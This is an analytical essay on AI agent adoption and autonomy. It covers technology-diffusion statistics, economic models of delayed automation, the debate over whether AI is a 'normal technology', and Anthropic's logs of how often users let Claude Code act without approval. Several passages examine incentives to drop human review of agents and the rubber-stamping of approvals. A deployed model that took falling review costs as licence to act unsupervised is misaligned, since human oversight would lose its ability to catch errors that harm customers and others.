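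Agents may not belong in the individual group, since both people and companies buy them. Technologies with both kinds of buyer spread the slowest, although Greene and colleagues had expected them to spread the fastest because they have two markets to grow in. This mixed group contains only 19 technologies, so the result could reflect which ones happened to be in it.

These statistics predict little about any single technology. The best statistical model combines features of technologies and countries, and it explains less than 32% of the variation in speed. Even among digital technologies, growth durations range from under 5 years to 40, with the middle half of the series between about 13 and 21 years. Knowing that an agent is cheap, digital and new would narrow a forecast only a little.

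Greene and colleagues also found no significant link between how fast technologies spread in a country and how strongly its people agreed that science and technology make life better or easier. Those answers measure a general outlook, and someone who thinks well of technology can still refuse to ride an elevator without an operator.

### Adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and it precedes the growth duration. Fink and colleagues estimate an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their method goes back to Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010).

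There is seldom a record of the first time anyone used a technology in a given country, so the method works out the date from the shape of the later data. In simplified form, it fits the equation

log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. If a country's use of tractors is still bending sharply in 1960, tractors probably arrived there recently. If it has settled into a nearly straight line, they arrived long before. Many series don't have a clear enough bend. Of 2,233 pairs of a country and a technology, Fink and colleagues got usable estimates for 57%. The rest were either too imprecise or placed the arrival more than ten years before the invention.

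Technologies vary widely around this average. Steam and motor ships took 119 years, telephones 51, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and 4G mobile networks 2. Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries.

According to Fink and colleagues, the lag fell from 50 years for technologies dating from before 1950 to 15 years for those dating from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to match to their detailed results, which include only two technologies from after 2000: 3G, with a lag of 7 years, and 4G, with a lag of 2 years. The average for all technologies invented since 1950 is between 16 and 17 years, so the 15-year figure may describe that longer period.

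The fall in lags is probably real, but two features of the data exaggerate it. First, recent inventions are too new to have long lags. The 4G data stop in 2023, 14 years after the first network opened, so no country could have a 4G lag of 41 years. Second, the mobile network figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so the figures can rise without anyone adopting the technology.

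Long adoption lags also include years when the technology was not worth having. Solar power has a lag of 56 years, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954, and for much of that time solar panels were far too expensive to compete with ordinary power stations. Software that runs over the internet has almost no adoption lag. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI services at launch, but about 25% a month later.

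### Generative AI on the same clock

Comparisons of how fast generative AI and older technologies spread depend on the starting date chosen for each. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) counts from the first usable product, using 1977 for the first mass-market personal computers, 1995 for the commercial internet, and 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Seven years after GPT-2, 45% of American workers used generative AI. The internet had reached 42% after about six years. The personal computer had reached 25% after seven years and 46% after sixteen.

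Counting from GPT-2 makes generative AI's spread look slower, because hardly any workers used GPT-2. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, generative AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years. The closest equivalent for computers is the 1981 IBM PC, which Esposito and Zhang treat as the mass standard. Three years after its launch, 25% of workers used a computer. Generative AI spread faster than the computer from either starting point, but its lead over the internet at work is small or doubtful.

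Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) also measures adoption from the first mass-market product. It finds that generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer did. With use at home included, generative AI spread faster than either the computer or the internet. But much of the use at work was occasional. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and only 10% used it every workday.

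The most recent figures come from a quarterly survey by the same three economists. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose rose from 44.6% to 61.8%, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026).

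The growth duration these figures imply depends on what share of workers will eventually use generative AI, which nobody knows. If every worker eventually uses it, the rise from 33.3% to 45.2% in a year and three quarters implies a k of about 0.29 and a growth duration of 15 years, slightly shorter than the median for digital technologies. If use levels off at 60% of workers, the same rise implies a k of about 0.51 and a growth duration of less than nine years, because generative AI would already be three quarters of the way to its ceiling. Both results are well within the range that Greene and colleagues found for earlier digital technologies.

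Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their workers, or at least report less use. Esposito and Zhang cite a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of American employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% did in October 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business. The share was 17% under the new question and had reached 24% by October 2026, so part of the increase from 10% to 24% comes from the change in wording.

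People with nearly the same job, and presumably access to much the same tools, also often differ in whether they use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used AI to help with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But the share of people using AI for a task they do never exceeded 70%, and for most tasks it was below half.

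The pattern across occupations supports the "individual users" claim better than Greene's data do. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work generative AI could affect. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use it less than those scores predict, and suggest that modest technical skills, compliance rules and concerns about data privacy may hold them back. Workers who use it more than predicted tend to have jobs with a lot of autonomy. The useful distinction may therefore be whether workers need someone's consent to use it, regardless of who pays for the subscription. Bick and colleagues also found little use in some work that involves care or safety, and think responsibility or liability may be a reason. But much of that work is physical or face to face, so generative AI may have less to offer there.

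### The falling price of AI

The price of AI has fallen faster than that of any other technology compared in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), so AI should face unusually little delay if lack of capital is what delays a technology. Roodman and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. They estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

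How quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the test and on how long ago AI first reached that score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium. Two years later, the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a separate estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

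These figures are for a fixed level of performance, but customers often switch to better models. A company that wants an agent for difficult work will probably want this year's best model, whose price has not yet had time to fall. A benchmark question is also much shorter than an agent's task, which may involve hundreds of steps and several failed attempts. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

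Price may not have been the main obstacle. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined businesses that connect Anthropic's models directly to their own software. The tasks they used the models for most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones, and usage was only weakly sensitive to price. The model's capabilities and the value of automating the task seemed to matter more. The sample consists of early adopters who had already decided to pay, so it can't show how many other companies were put off by the price.

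Appel and colleagues also explain why "little capital" is only partly true. Generative AI spreads quickly because it runs on computers and networks that people already have, and because they only need to type or speak to use it. For complex work, however, the model needs information from across the company, and some firms may first have to spend heavily on modernising their data systems. The need for this kind of complementary investment slowed AT&T, and a cheaper model does not reduce it.

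Falling prices could still affect how closely people supervise agents, by making human review a larger share of the total cost. Suppose an agent's work on a task costs $10 and a person's review of it also costs $10. If the price of the agent's work falls 13-fold, the review accounts for 93% of the total cost. The employer then has a stronger reason to drop the review, even though the lower price is not evidence that dropping it is safe.

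### Attended and unattended use

Almost all of these statistics count use, whether or not a person is supervising. They can therefore show whether cost holds a technology back, but they contain hardly any information about permission to run it unattended. For example, Greene and Fink both include telephones in their data, and a telephone counts the same whether an operator or a machine connects its calls. Americans acquired millions of telephones while operators still handled nearly every call, so a curve of telephone ownership would show rapid growth in the years when automation was delayed. A separate series for dial telephones records unattended operation, but few technologies have a comparable series.

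Other series have the same gap. Fink and colleagues measure aviation by the passengers and freight that aircraft carry, regardless of how many people are in the cockpit. Greene and colleagues include crop harvesters but count those with and without drivers alike. Their sample also consists of technologies successful enough for someone to keep statistics on them, so it misses failures like Sedasys, as the case histories do.

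Surveys of generative AI also don't measure how closely people supervise it, because they ask workers whether they use it for their job. A manager who has a chatbot tidy an email and a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight both answer yes. Adoption could reach 100% with a person still approving every step, or stay at 45% even if those users stopped checking the AI's work entirely.

Measures of the working hours that AI assists can miss work that agents do unsupervised. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in the working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all work hours. Their later series, such as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), rely on how long workers say they spent actively using generative AI, so they leave out work an agent does overnight while its owner sleeps. If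 programmers stopped watching their agents altogether, the measured share of hours that AI assists would fall.

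## Theories of why automation is delayed

Adoption figures can show that a technology spread slowly, but they rarely show why. Economists have mostly looked for the cause in how the rest of the organisation works, which may have to change before a machine is worth using. That could explain why a firm doesn't buy an agent, but it is less useful for explaining why someone who already has one still approves its every step. That depends more on how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it.

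### The integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross built a mathematical model of how one task can delay the automation of a whole firm. The firm carries out n activities, such as billing customers and installing equipment. Each activity depends on its own task and on one task shared by all the activities, called the integral task. This was connecting calls at AT&T, and it might be final assembly in a factory.

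Either a person or a machine can do each task. Automating a task costs a fixed amount θ and cuts the running cost of every activity that uses it by ½α. An activity also costs less, by an amount β, when its own task and the integral task use the same method, whether manual or automatic. The running cost of activity i is

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·m

where γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the integral task and 0 if it hasn't, γᵢ is the equivalent for the activity's own task, and m is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

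This leaves the firm three sensible choices. (Automating everything except the integral task saves no more than automating the integral task alone, and costs n times as much.)

| What the firm automates | Running cost of each activity | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0 |
| Only the integral task | 1 − ½α | θ |
| Every task | 1 − α − β | (n + 1)θ |

Automating only the integral task lowers running costs if ½α is greater than β. If β is greater, running costs rise, and the firm should not adopt the machine even if it is free. Automating every task always lowers running costs by α per activity, but the firm then has to pay for n + 1 changes.

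Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.15 and the firm has ten activities. Each activity costs 0.85 when people do everything, 0.90 when a machine does only the integral task, and 0.65 when machines do everything. Making eleven changes together would cut running costs by almost a quarter, but the most obvious single change, using a machine for only the integral task, would lose money. A manager who tried that change alone would correctly decide against it.

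According to Feigenbaum and Gross, a firm can get out of this position if its market grows, which spreads the fixed cost over more sales, or if the machine becomes cheaper or better. Both happened at AT&T.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that operators did several tasks at once and AT&T could not separate them. They rejected it because AT&T did separate the tasks when it automated, giving jobs such as writing billing tickets to other workers. Automation was difficult because connecting calls was linked to the rest of the business.

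The model shows why a firm might get stuck, but it can't be used to predict for how many years, because it has no dates. Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β for AT&T. Their evidence that β was large is the long list of things AT&T had to change and the shifts in its workforce. The model also contains only one firm, a monopolist, so it leaves out the new competitor that has never organised anything around human workers and therefore has no mismatch.

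For software agents, β is probably smaller than it was for telephone switches, which forced even callers to change their habits. An agent can read the same emails and fill in the same forms as the person it replaces, so the colleagues it works with may not need to do anything differently. The agent's speed can still create a mismatch. If it drafts a hundred contracts overnight and a lawyer has to approve each one, the firm gets few of the benefits until it changes how it approves contracts.

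### Tools that slot in and tools that need a new system

Feigenbaum and Gross use a distinction from the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues between AI "point solutions", which fit into existing work, and "system solutions", which need a new system around them. Fraud detection is a point solution. An online shop that sent customers goods before they ordered them, and took back whatever they didn't want, would need a system solution because it would have to reorganise its deliveries and returns.

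The same distinction applies to automation. A store can add a robot that scans supermarket shelves for gaps without reorganizing other work. A robot waiter is harder to add because a waiter also takes orders, clears tables and brings the bill, all in time with the kitchen and the diners. The restaurant needs a robot that does all of this or another way to get it done. When the US tax agency replaced manual processing of returns with computers, it had to make changes across the whole agency.

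A single machine can belong to both groups. The barcode scanners that shops adopted in the 1970s saved some labour at the checkout, but to get the full benefit, shops also needed stock-control software, trained staff, and suppliers who printed barcodes on their packaging.

Agents vary just as much in how easily they fit into existing work. Coding agents fit unusually well because most software teams already test and review each other's changes and keep old versions in case something goes wrong. These precautions were designed for human programmers, but they also work on an agent's code. An agent that decides how much stock a retailer should order has no comparable set of checks to fit into. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, applies the AT&T argument to AI and recommends asking how each use connects with a firm's other production processes.

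Interdependence mainly causes purchase delay, but it can also cause permission delay. When many other tasks rely on an agent's output, an error spreads further before anyone corrects it, so the agent's owner has more reason to keep checking its work.

### Complementary investment

The electric motor is the usual example of a technology that needed complementary investment before it raised productivity. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of how American factories electrified. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Even factory owners who installed electric motors gained little from them, so the delay was not simply a failure to notice the technology's benefits.

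A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when machines had their own motors and owners could arrange them in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling production, and workers with more autonomy, whom firms had to hire and train differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment. Rinehart quotes David's judgement that factory electrification gained real momentum in the United States only after 1914–17.

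Rinehart gives the tractor as a second example. Inventors built the first ones in the 1890s, but farmers in the Wheat Belt did not adopt them until the 1920s, and those in the Corn Belt until the 1930s. As with electric motors, part of the delay was a wait for better machines, so not all of it was time spent reorganising.

In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a general explanation for such delays, which they called the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to spend time on training and new procedures. This work is an investment, but statistics mostly don't count it as output. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year, then moves ten people to redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return and the firm makes 120 units, measured productivity is 20% higher than at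 the start. Measured productivity is too low during the redesign because it leaves out the value of the new procedures, and the whole gain is recorded in the year the extra units are made, even though the earlier redesign contributed to it.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under the direction of researchers, points out that a lack of economy-wide gains could mean either that AI is integrating slowly or that it is in the early part of a J-curve. The curve also describes productivity, not whether firms let agents work unattended, so a firm could allow this from the first day and still spend two years learning how to make money from its agents.

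Only some of the causes that delayed electrification apply to software agents, which companies can install without rebuilding their premises. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, and that an AI system can't learn it passively. Each industry, and sometimes each company, may have to go through its own period of trial and error, and privacy concerns can stop companies from pooling what they learn. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help put its models to use, which suggests that fitting the models into a company takes work.

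The same guide gives another reason why buying an agent may achieve little. Earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI can now do, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. If a builder waits six months for a planning decision, an agent that prepares the application in an hour instead of a week saves less than a week.

Some complementary investments affect how much freedom a company gives an agent. The company can give the agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, record what it does, and install a cut-off that stops it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor list these as alternatives to having a person approve every action. A company that has built these safeguards can let an agent work alone sooner than one with the same agent and no safeguards.

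### Who bears the loss

Even when a company has finished reorganising, someone has to decide whether to stop checking the agent's work. A simple inequality describes the choice.

Let r be the cost of having a person review one action, p the probability that the action contains a serious error, L the loss such an error causes, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The person or body making the decision, the decider, bears a share b of any loss. Without review, the decider's expected loss per action is p·b·L. With review, it is r + (1 − d)·p·b·L. Dropping review therefore pays when

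r > d·p·b·L

The right-hand side is the loss that the decider avoids through review. The table shows three cases with invented numbers. In all three, a review costs $0.50, one action in 1,000 contains a serious error, and each such error costs $2,000.

| Case | d | b | Loss that review saves the decider, per action | Better choice for the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decider bears the whole loss | 0.5 | 1 | $1.00 | Keep review |
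| The decider bears a quarter of the loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.25 | Drop review |
| The decider bears the whole loss, but the reviewer catches few errors | 0.1 | 1 | $0.20 | Drop review |

In the second case, dropping review benefits the decider but costs others more. Over 1,000 actions, it saves $500 in reviewers' time and causes an extra $1,000 of losses. The decider pays $250 of those losses and comes out $250 ahead, while customers or other outsiders lose $750. A worker who uses an agent against company policy may be in a similar position, because the worker keeps the time saved and the employer pays for many of the mistakes.

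The third case can arise without selfishness. If reviewers approve nearly everything without looking closely, review costs money and prevents little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen often. They argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins the business. In the inequality, rubber-stamping lowers d, and the competitor gains an advantage by not paying r.

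A cheap automatic check can also lead a careful owner to drop human review. Suppose a program costing one cent per action catches 60% of the errors in the first case. That leaves 0.4 errors per 1,000 actions. A person who catches half of those saves $0.40 per action but costs $0.50, so the owner now does better without the person, even though the agent has not improved.

Unlike a user, a regulator doesn't receive the savings when a company stops paying for review, but the public may blame it for an accident. Let s be the share of the review cost that matters to whoever decides whether to keep review. That person or agency gains by dropping review when s·r > d·p·b·L. An owner who pays the reviewers has an s of 1. If a regulator's s is 0, it never gains by dropping review as long as errors are possible and reviewers catch some of them.

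In practice, companies lobby and politicians complain about costs, so a regulator's s is probably above zero. Suppose it is 0.05, and the regulator takes blame as seriously as if it bore the whole loss. With the other numbers unchanged, an owner who bears the whole loss drops review once fewer than one action in 2,000 contains an error, while the regulator waits until the rate is below one in 40,000. If the error rate starts at one in 1,000 and halves every year, the owner waits one year and the regulator more than five. If it halves every four months, the owner waits four months and the regulator about 21. Faster technical progress therefore shortens the gap between them from more than four years to less than a year and a half.

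Historical cases only partly support the theory that regulators delay automation because they have an incentive to avoid blame. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots while the pilots' union was still objecting, so the regulator was less cautious than the union. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews, but withdrew it three years later. These decisions suggest that regulators also respond to other considerations.

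Historical evidence is better for what happens when b is low. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that competed at the expense of safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies could do this because workers and customers bore much of the harm and found it hard to judge the danger beforehand. Regulation stopped this by making companies pay for poor safety, which raised b in the inequality.

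The inequality uses average losses, so it understates the caution of an owner whom a single error could ruin. It can also overstate that owner's caution, because a company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of damage can't pay more than a tenth of it. The inequality also treats p as known. When nobody has used an agent for a certain kind of work, a cautious decision-maker will assume a high error rate and may keep requiring review for years after the true rate has fallen.

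Every term in the inequality applies to agents as much as to elevators or aircraft. With agents, however, the decider is often an individual user, whose s is 1 and whose b, at work, is well below 1. The theory predicts a short permission delay for such users, perhaps shorter than it should be.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor combine several of these explanations into a general forecast. They divide progress into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (people's decisions to use the products) and diffusion (the wider changes in firms, laws and habits). Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a breakthrough in AI methods doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet were normal, and don't mean that it is unimportant.

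Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and almost none use modern methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety. It is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used, and regulators such as the FDA enforce caution in some fields.

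This evidence is weaker than it looks as a guide to automation lags. In a prediction task, a complex model may be hardly more accurate than a simple one, in which case institutions that use the simple one haven't delayed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many predictions about people and events have a large error that no method can remove. Their list also shows that institutions let formulas influence decisions about prison and child welfare, provided the formulas were simple enough to understand. This suggests that, given two equally accurate agents, institutions may sooner approve the one whose reasoning people can inspect.

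They also compare chess with driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make each version safe enough for public roads before they could collect the data for the next one. This is a good explanation of why some machines take so long to become capable. But most of that time comes before the feasibility date, so it counts as capability delay and doesn't show that people hold back machines that are ready.

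*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later clarified the argument. It predicts slow effects even if AI's capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so it says that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's opinion of the theory. It also distinguishes deployment from diffusion, since people may not use what a company releases. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

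Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that one old source of delay has gone, though they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. In the 1990s, people waited for computers to become affordable, and many tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before paying for it at home. Now a new capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. This change could have more effect on when users let agents work unsupervised, since a software update can offer all of them that option on the same day.

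Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy, not misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. The review inequality leads to the same conclusion. An attacker doesn't bear the victims' losses, so b is close to zero and the attacker has little reason to pay for review.

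A theory that is consistent with any advance in capability has to be tested in some other way. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told the magazine Asterisk that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. This is a sensible test because such an assistant would need little complementary investment. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter has already acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can complete certain very long tasks with little or no human help. Its example was a team of Google agents that reportedly built an operating system for $916, though it criticised Google for not releasing the code or the thousands of lines of instructions.

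### Critics who expect faster change

AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis predictor, while a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot by typing a question. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that much of this use has bypassed the institutions they work for. It argues that a language model is "near-trivial to integrate into various workflows" because it interacts with people roughly as a junior colleague would.

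Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a lower figure, from an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures measure doctors' use of chatbots for advice. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment and is still liable for it. The AI Futures Project has a good case that purchase delay has almost disappeared for tools that individuals use, but its medical example provides little evidence about permission for AI to act alone.

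Its argument is stronger for AI companies. They are lightly regulated, they know how to use their own models, and they keep most of the benefit when their research speeds up. Interdependence is also less of a problem, because the people who built the tool would be the ones reorganising the work. If the causes described above explain long automation lags, AI research is among the fields least likely to have one.

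*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but disputes that slow diffusion makes AI an ordinary technology. It argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". This objection matters less here, because how long it will take for agents to be permitted is a question about institutions. The critique also argues that AI is less like the personal computer or electricity than like search engines, social media or the smartphone, which took years rather than decades to take off. That objection matters for forecasts, because the different comparison gives a much shorter delay.

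### Agents that do their own integration work

A more direct challenge to the historical analogy is that a capable agent could do the work that delayed earlier machines, such as redesigning factories around electric motors. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve "their own deployment bottlenecks", in which case past rates of diffusion would be a poor guide. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, attributes a similar argument to people who expect rapid change. They argue that earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs, whereas AI might adapt to existing jobs.

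In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, such an agent would lower θ, the cost of automating each task, for all tasks at once. As θ approaches zero, automating everything becomes profitable even for a firm that would lose money by automating only the integral task. The model that explains AT&T's slowness would then predict rapid change. How much a better agent lowers θ depends on what θ includes. If it is mostly technical work, such as connecting databases, converting old records and writing instructions, agents can already do some of it, and a better agent will do more. If it is mostly the time people need to learn new roles and agree on who is responsible for what, a better agent helps less.

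The argument is also partly circular. An agent can reorganise a company's systems, and so remove the obstacles to using it, only if the owner first gives it access to the company's files and the authority to change them. A company that will not let an agent update a customer's address without approval is unlikely to let it rebuild the customer database. An agent can still help a cautious owner by preparing changes for people to approve, which is slower but doesn't require trust at the start.

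An agent also can't do all the integration work that lies outside the company. It can write an application to a regulator and make its own work easier to check, which lowers r and raises d, but it can't decide whether the regulator accepts the application or whether a supplier agrees to negotiate with software. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help here too, by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might be possible, but officials would have to accept advice from the systems they are supposed to restrain. Sarma and colleagues doubt that current evidence can settle the matter, because it comes from systems much less capable than those the argument is about.

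Competition could make the integration problem less important. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that new companies, lightly regulated countries, or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could use agents freely and overtake more cautious rivals. A new company has no old system to convert, so it avoids the mismatch cost β that held back AT&T. This argument is strongest where anyone can enter the market. A start-up built around agents can offer bookkeeping at half the usual price and take customers from established firms within a year or two. A new airline, however, can't operate with one pilot, because it needs the same certificate as existing airlines.

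## Usage records and surveys of how much freedom agents get

If the freedom agents get depends mainly on who bears the consequences of their mistakes, people using agents for their own work should quickly stop checking them, and companies that are accountable for the results should take longer. AI companies' usage logs and surveys of executives allow a rough check of this prediction. In the logs, users give agents a good deal of freedom, but most of the surveys show that companies give them little.

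### Approvals and interruptions in Anthropic's logs

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from the first instruction to the last. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude judge how risky each call was, whether a person seemed to be involved, and whether anyone could undo the action.

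Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking the user to confirm each action, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic thinks this suggests that users' trust grows steadily, but adds that some users may have been changing a setting they never liked, since the product asked for approval by default at the time.

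Another possible explanation is that the heaviest users differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who used a coding agent that often may have been willing to let it run from the first week, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Data on the same users over time would distinguish growing trust from selection.

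Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may be setting harder tasks, which need more correction.

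Interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Each one shows that someone was watching at that moment, but the log doesn't record whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have done so.

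Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In about a third of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval. This makes permission harder to measure from logs, because an agent that stops to ask may have less freedom in practice than its user was willing to give it.

A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the API calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because, when it checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved but sometimes found a person where there was none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore appear to have run with nobody involved, although someone may have checked the finished work in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't see.

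People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Checking every step takes far more work in a task with hundreds of steps than in a task with three, so users have more reason to stop doing it. People who assign complex tasks may also be experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom anyway.

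Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure counts actions rather than tasks, so it can understate how many tasks include an irreversible step. If an agent handles each complaint by reading 99 records and then sending the customer one email, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, but every complaint involves one. The sample also gives extra weight to work made up of many small steps, such as repeated edits to the same files, which probably lowers the share further. However, some of the most alarming calls may not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades it saw took place, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests.

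Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The study covers only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026. It is good evidence that programmers let agents act alone then, but much weaker evidence about anyone else.

### The claimed deployment overhang

The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed during the study. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests this was because its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

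Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If this is right, an automation lag is already under way in software.

Anthropic's main argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each better model if ability had set the limit. It infers that some of the growth came from users' increasing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Its second piece of evidence is that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also mentions METR's estimate that an Anthropic model could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that the time a task takes a person is not comparable with the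 time an agent runs.

The smooth rise is reasonable evidence that ability was not the only limit, but it doesn't show how large the overhang is. The length of a turn depends on more than permission. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous, and a user whose jobs take two minutes has no reason to let an agent run for an hour. The staff figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that the agent got better and people had less to correct, which would mean that a delay caused by limited capability was ending.

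The evidence also does little to establish whether agents had reached their feasibility date, which would require showing that an agent could have worked alone for longer and done the job as well as a programmer. Anthropic's study measured how long people let the agent work, but did not test what would have happened if they had left it alone.

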